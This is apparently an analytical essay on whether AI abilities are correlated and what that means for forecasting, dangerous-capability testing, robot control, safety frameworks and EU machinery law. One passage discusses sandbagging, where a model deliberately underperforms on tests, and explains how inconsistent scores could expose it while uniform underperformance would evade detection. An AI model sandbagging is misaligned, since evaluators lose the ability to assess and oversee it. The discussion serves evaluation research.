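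Yang and colleagues' scale for robot policies uses nearly the same equation as Epoch AI's, but it gives each policy an offset on each benchmark. Epoch AI's equation has no such term, so it predicts the same score on a given benchmark for any two models with the same capability, even if one specialises in coding and the other in mathematics. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for those two fields.

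Observational scaling laws allow for more than one ability. An ordinary scaling law predicts how a model's errors fall as its size, training data and computation grow. In 2024, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues replaced size with the principal components of a model's existing benchmark scores, then fitted a curve from those components to performance on a new task. Kearns objects that the main component is again mostly a stand-in for size, and that the method ignores measurement error and fits the observed benchmarks too closely. In Kearns's alternative, size influences a set of abilities, which influence scores that also contain error. This alternative was more accurate at predicting benchmarks left out of the fitting.

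A third method, ADeLe, starts from the questions instead of the scores. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues wrote 18 rubrics for rating how much a question demands of different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning. A model's results on the rated questions give its ability profile, which is its level on each scale. If a question demands more knowledge than a model has, the model will probably fail it, even if it reasons well.

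Zhou and colleagues applied the method to 15 language models and 63 tasks. It predicted success on individual questions better than methods that learned from the questions' text, especially on new tasks and benchmarks. Because the method measures each ability separately, it doesn't require abilities to be correlated, but it needs a scale for every demand that affects success. To predict whether a robot will get a peg into a hole, evaluators would probably have to add scales for precision, force and timing.

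### Is one number enough?

In a study of economic benchmarks, which approximate paid professional work and the use of software tools, Zhu tested how much a single index misses. He analysed four of these benchmarks and eight others, such as tests of scientific knowledge, in 96 configurations of leading models.

The first analysis tested whether the economic benchmarks vary together in a way that the general factor doesn't explain. After an adjustment for release date, the second-largest dimension in the data had an eigenvalue, a measure of the variance it captures, of 0.91. Under parallel analysis, the rule Zhu had fixed in advance, the eigenvalue had to exceed 1.57, so economic work did not count as a separate ability.

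The second analysis was predictive. Zhu hid each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the remaining eleven benchmarks.

| Information used | Error, in standard deviations | Share of variance predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Release date and scale | 0.741 | 46% |
| Average of the other benchmarks | 0.474 | 77% |
| Three factors from the other benchmarks | 0.433 | 81% |

The average of eleven benchmarks predicts the twelfth well. The twelve benchmarks have an average rank correlation of 0.79. If every pair of tests were correlated at that level, predicting one test from the other eleven would give an error of 0.478, almost exactly what Zhu found. But three factors predicted better than the average did, so the average leaves out useful information.

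The two analyses give different results because a pattern must stand out from chance in 96 rows of data to count in the structural analysis, but only has to reduce errors slightly but consistently to count in the predictive one. Here the reduction is about 9%. The extra factors also improved predictions of the eight other benchmarks, so they aren't specific to economic work.

The advantage of three factors appeared with linear methods, which add up weighted scores, but reversed with decision trees, which sort models by a series of cut-offs. The trees predicted economic scores less well overall, so the linear result deserves more weight. More seriously, Zhu left the other three economic benchmarks in the data when predicting the fourth. The 77% may therefore overstate how well academic tests alone would predict a new kind of work, and robot control is further from those tests than office work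 is.

### Knowing what moves together but not when

A correlation stays the same if every system's score rises by the same amount, so it doesn't measure how fast the average is rising.

Robot policies show that forecasts of when capabilities will improve can fail badly even when scores are correlated. Yang and colleagues could predict a policy's results on a hidden benchmark fairly well from its other results. But until a policy called G0.5 came out in June 2026, the best policy's capability had risen by about 70 Elo points a year, and since then it has risen at a rate of about 730 a year. On a task that the best policy completes half the time, a year of progress at the earlier pace would raise its success rate to 60%, compared with 98.5% at the new pace.

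To see what a forecaster would have expected, Yang and colleagues drew a straight line through the record-setting policies released before May 2026 and extended it. The eight record-setting policies of the next six months were 116 points above the line on average, and only one fell below it. No one could have predicted this from the correlations between benchmarks.

The size of a capability gain depends on the scale used to measure it. General capability has no natural unit, as the Effective Altruism Forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues. Benchmark scores can usually show that one model is better than another, but the distance between them depends on an assumption, such as the shape of the curve in Epoch's equation. Other curves fit benchmark data just as well and give different distances. Stretching the top of a scale can turn steady progress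 into acceleration while leaving every rank, and therefore every rank correlation, unchanged. Claims about which abilities are correlated are therefore safer than claims about how fast capability is growing.

However, the robot speed-up does not depend entirely on the Elo scale. On the randomised version of RoboTwin 2.0, the best average score stayed at 46% for over a year, then rose to 76% between August and October 2026. On RoboDojo, the best average doubled from 21% to 42% within four months of the benchmark's release. The "ten times as fast" figure applies only to the Elo scale, but many tasks that policies had failed for a year became feasible in a few months.

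If the recent pace continues, Yang and colleagues expect the best policy to saturate RoboDojo around September 2027, meaning it would succeed at least half the time on 90% of the benchmark's tasks. The 95% interval runs from April 2027 to January 2028. The forecast covers only policies with task-by-task results, so it leaves out Claude Fable 5.2, whose average on RoboDojo was already well above that of the best robot policy in November. Evaluators will need a replacement soon, but a benchmark that followed the past trend in difficulty would arrive around July 2027 and last only about eight months.

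### Can a few tests stand in for many?

Correlated abilities would make oversight easier because evaluators could run a few tests and infer the results of the rest. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) already makes limited use of general benchmarks. Google assesses dangerous capabilities before it first releases a new frontier model. To help decide whether a later version needs another full assessment, it considers general benchmark results and the model's origin, size and the kinds of data it handles.

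Such a check could miss a narrow gain. If a model improves by 20 points on one of ten benchmarks and stays the same on the other nine, its average rises by only two points. Google may therefore also run short versions of its dangerous-capability tests. These can detect gains in the abilities they cover, but not in an ability that nobody thought to test.

Strong correlations also make a missing ability easier to notice. Some models may sandbag, which means performing worse on a test than in real use. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists sandbagging among the capabilities that need more research. If a model's score on one dangerous task is far below what its other scores predict, evaluators have a reason to investigate. If they used a single comparison test and investigated any score more than two standard errors below the prediction, the gap would have to be 1.4 standard deviations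 at a correlation of 0.73, but only 0.9 standard deviations at a correlation of 0.9.

This check would miss a model that held back equally on every test, because its scores would still fit the expected pattern. A low score can also have an innocent cause, especially in robotics, where GPT-6 Astra's success rate on one set of tasks rose from 43% to 90% as engineers improved its harness. So a surprising gap is not evidence of deception in itself, but it is a reason to try another harness or more practice.

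### Several thresholds at once

The same correlations that save on testing can carry a system past several danger thresholds together. Suppose there are three dangerous abilities and that half of all systems exceed the threshold for each. If the scores are normally distributed and every pair correlates at r, the chance that a system exceeds all three is

1/8 + 3 arcsin(r)/(4π)

By symmetry, the chance that it exceeds none is the same.

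| Correlation, r | No threshold | One or two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 75% | 12.5% |
| 0.50 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.73 | 32% | 36% | 32% |
| 0.90 | 39% | 22% | 39% |

Systems exceed an average of 1.5 thresholds in every row. Stronger correlations only change how the risks are distributed among systems. At a correlation of 0.9, the share of systems that exceed at least one threshold falls from 87.5% to 61%, so fewer systems need special safeguards. But the share that need all three sets of safeguards at once triples.

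Three dangerous abilities may be no more harmful in one system than spread across three. They are more harmful together if one helps with another, for example if a model can both break into a factory's network and operate the machines inside.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows that very different abilities can advance in one model. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It also ranks sixth among Yang and colleagues' 44 robot policies. A single model can't establish a correlation. Even if the abilities were correlated, OpenAI's safeguards against hacking would not necessarily prevent harm from a robot arm.

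Correlated gains can still arrive in stages. If thresholds differ in difficulty, systems whose abilities rise together will pass the easier ones first, in roughly the same order each time. Passing an easy threshold then gives warning of the harder ones. How useful that warning is depends on how fast abilities improve. For two robot tasks 400 Elo points apart in difficulty, the warning would have lasted nearly six years at the pace before June 2026, but would last less than seven months at the pace since then.

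### Can developers withhold a single ability?

A developer might want a model that writes good code but can't control a robot. Leaving out robot data may not be enough. In the earlier model of scale and transfer, this removes only the effort aimed at robot control, while scale and transfer from other tasks still contribute to the score. General-purpose models seem to be an example of this, since they control robots although their developers have disclosed no training for it.

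How hard it is to remove a highly correlated ability depends on why it is correlated with others. If two abilities are correlated because developers usually work on both, a developer can stop working on one. If they rely on the same internal knowledge, such as where objects are in a picture, removing one is likely to damage the other. To find out which, developers have to train a model without the ability or try to remove it, then measure what else changes.

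Physical control is easier to restrict than most other dangerous abilities because a model can't move anything without a machine, whereas it can explain how to make a weapon in plain text. A developer or robot maker can limit access to the machine even if the model keeps the ability. That becomes much harder once a developer has released the model's parameters, because anyone can then connect the model to a robot.

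### Uneven abilities and hidden strengths

When abilities are uneven, developers can match safeguards to particular dangers. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons without restricting every other use. Similarly, a robot's operator could reasonably let GPT-6 Astra tidy a table but keep it away from work that requires millimetre accuracy near people, because it succeeded on 11.3% of high-precision tasks in EBench.

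However, a system with ordinary scores on every test may still have a strength that nobody has measured. Suppose a model is exactly average on one test, and 20 untested abilities each become dangerous at one standard deviation above average. If those abilities are uncorrelated with the test, about three of them will be past that point, on average. The average falls to 1.4 at a correlation of 0.73 and to 0.2 at 0.9.

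More testing can still miss abilities, because evaluators can test only those they have thought of and the results depend on the tools they give the model. A policy that fails with one harness may succeed with another. Limits can also disappear between versions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists sudden changes in capabilities with scale as a limitation of its risk assessment. A safeguard that relies on the model's poor precision will fail without notice if the next version is precise, so the safeguard's owner has to repeat the precision test with every update.

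### Do safety frameworks test for robot control?

The main safety frameworks of the three leading American developers set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describe the safeguards each threshold requires. None has a threshold for controlling robots.

| Framework | Areas with thresholds | Mention of physical control |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, automated research | Robotics, as a field that AI might research |
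| Google, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research and misalignment | None |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Laboratory equipment, in the highest biology threshold |

Anthropic's mention of robotics concerns AI that could do the work of large teams of robotics researchers, not AI that moves robots. The company also limits its evaluations in this area to AI research for now, partly because that is easier to assess. OpenAI's framework may soon change, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting it.

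There is a reasonable case for leaving robot control out of the capabilities OpenAI tracks. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it creates a plausible, measurable and severe risk that is new and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A severe harm is one that kills or badly injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Minor injuries caused by robots are a matter for product safety, and even a fatal accident with one industrial arm would fall far short of OpenAI's standard.

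Two developments could weaken this case. If a large fleet of robots all ran the same model, a single fault or successful attack could affect every machine. Better robot control may also supply the missing part of a danger that the frameworks already track. A model might know every step of making a biological threat but fail at the physical work. OpenAI's highest biology threshold covers a model that can complete the whole process without human help when connected to tools and equipment.

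Small gains in reliability at each step could then greatly increase how often a system completes a long task. A system that completes each step of a 20-step laboratory procedure 90% of the time will finish the whole procedure in 12% of attempts. At 98% per step, it will finish in 67%. The system could therefore cross a biology threshold without learning any biology, and a test of its knowledge would miss the change. To guard against this, evaluators need to test laboratory work with the best available equipment and robot policies, but they don't need a general score for robot skill.

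### Who answers for the robot in Europe?

European law separates responsibility for the model from responsibility for the machine. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for model developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and names four main risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which shows how the company's practices fit the code and a similar Californian law, has risk tiers for the same four (OpenAI, 2026). Developers must also look for other large-scale risks, but the framework has no separate tier for robot control.

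The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and due to apply from January 2027, makes manufacturers responsible for the safety of their machines. They must assess the hazards before selling a machine, including those from software that changes its own behaviour. This works well for ordinary accidents, because a company that builds a robot arm knows how hard the arm can squeeze and where people will stand, while the developer of a general-purpose model may not even know that the arm exists.

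The division is less clear when somebody adds the model later. Under the regulation, a person who makes a substantial modification generally takes on the manufacturer's duties if the original manufacturer did not plan the change and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing one. The modification can be digital, so a factory that connects a general-purpose model to an old robot arm could become responsible for the safety of the result, even though it cannot inspect the model's training.

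If the developer replaces the model with a newer version, the robot may also behave differently even though nobody at the factory has changed anything. Strong correlations would let the factory infer from published scores whether the new version was likely to be better or worse at its task. But when Claude Opus 4.7 replaced Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's navigation tests, the total score stayed about the same while individual skills rose and fell. The factory would therefore have to repeat its own safety tests after an update.

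### Recognising a hazard and avoiding it

Some benchmarks test physical safety directly. Google DeepMind introduced one, ASIMOV, in 2025 and based many of its questions on images and hospital injury reports. A model has to judge whether an action or instruction, such as putting a soft toy on a hot stove, would be dangerous or otherwise undesirable. A later version added videos of risky situations and limits on what a robot may handle.

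Such tests measure only whether a model recognises a hazard. Whether a robot avoids the hazard also depends on how accurately the model locates the object, how quickly it reacts and how firmly the gripper closes. In RoboSemanticBench, a policy trained to write out its reasoning often answered an arithmetic question correctly and then picked up the wrong block. A robot could likewise correctly explain why a knife is dangerous and still swing it towards someone.

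Hazard recognition and precise control may also improve at different times. Hazard recognition depends on language, pictures and common sense, so it will probably improve with a model's general ability. Precise control has lagged behind in general-purpose models. A rising ASIMOV score could therefore make a robot look safer even if its movements have not improved. Evaluators also need physical tests of force, speed and stopping distance. Engineers can enforce limits on all three outside the model, so that the robot stops even if the model makes a mistake.

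### Would a rule based on robot data cover these models?

If embodied training were the main source of physical skill, regulators could require extra tests for any model trained on robot data. Developers would know before training whether the rule applied, and the tests could happen before release. The rule would also cover many of the systems best at precise movement, since robot policies still beat GPT-6 Astra on high-precision tasks.

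But the rule would miss a general-purpose model that a customer later connects to a robot, if the model wasn't trained on robot data. In RoboColosseum's Open Track, that could leave out the stronger system, because general-purpose models made slightly more progress on average than VLAs. The rule could also miss part of a combined system. When Astra uses π0.5 to move an arm, the rule would cover π0.5 but not the model that decides what the arm should do.

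Robot data is also hard to define. Qwen-RobotManip learned largely from videos of human hands that software had turned into artificial robot recordings, and ordinary web data contains videos of robots and code for controlling them. A broad definition would cover almost every leading model, but developers could avoid a narrow one by replacing robot recordings with videos of people. Outsiders would struggle to check whether a model met either definition, because developers rarely publish their training data.

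Regulators could base the rule on something else.

| Trigger | Model connected to a robot later | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Robot data in training | Not covered without such data | Hard to define and check |
| Score on physical tests | Covered if the score is high enough | The score depends on the harness |
| Use to control a machine | Covered | Applies only after release |

Anthropic has moved towards the last of these. The *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) added controls, effective 12 November, for cases in which Claude takes physical actions autonomously. These controls depend on what Claude is doing, so they apply whether or not the model has trained on robot data. The *Usage Policy* (2026) covers anyone who submits inputs to Anthropic's products, including businesses that reach Claude through a cloud provider.

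A company's policy can't bind the users of other models, and it may be difficult to enforce because the exchange between a model and its harness can look much the same whether the robot arm is real or simulated. The robot's manufacturer or operator always knows which it is, so a rule about use would work better if it also placed duties on them, as the Machinery Regulation does.

Tests before release would still be useful, because a rule about use comes too late for a model whose parameters anyone can download. The tests would have to include physical tasks with a good harness, even if the developers never intended the model to control a robot, because general scores don't predict physical ability well enough to replace them. At the correlation of 0.47 between spatial questions and manipulation, a model with an average score on the questions would have about a one in eight chance of being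 more than one standard deviation above average at controlling an arm.
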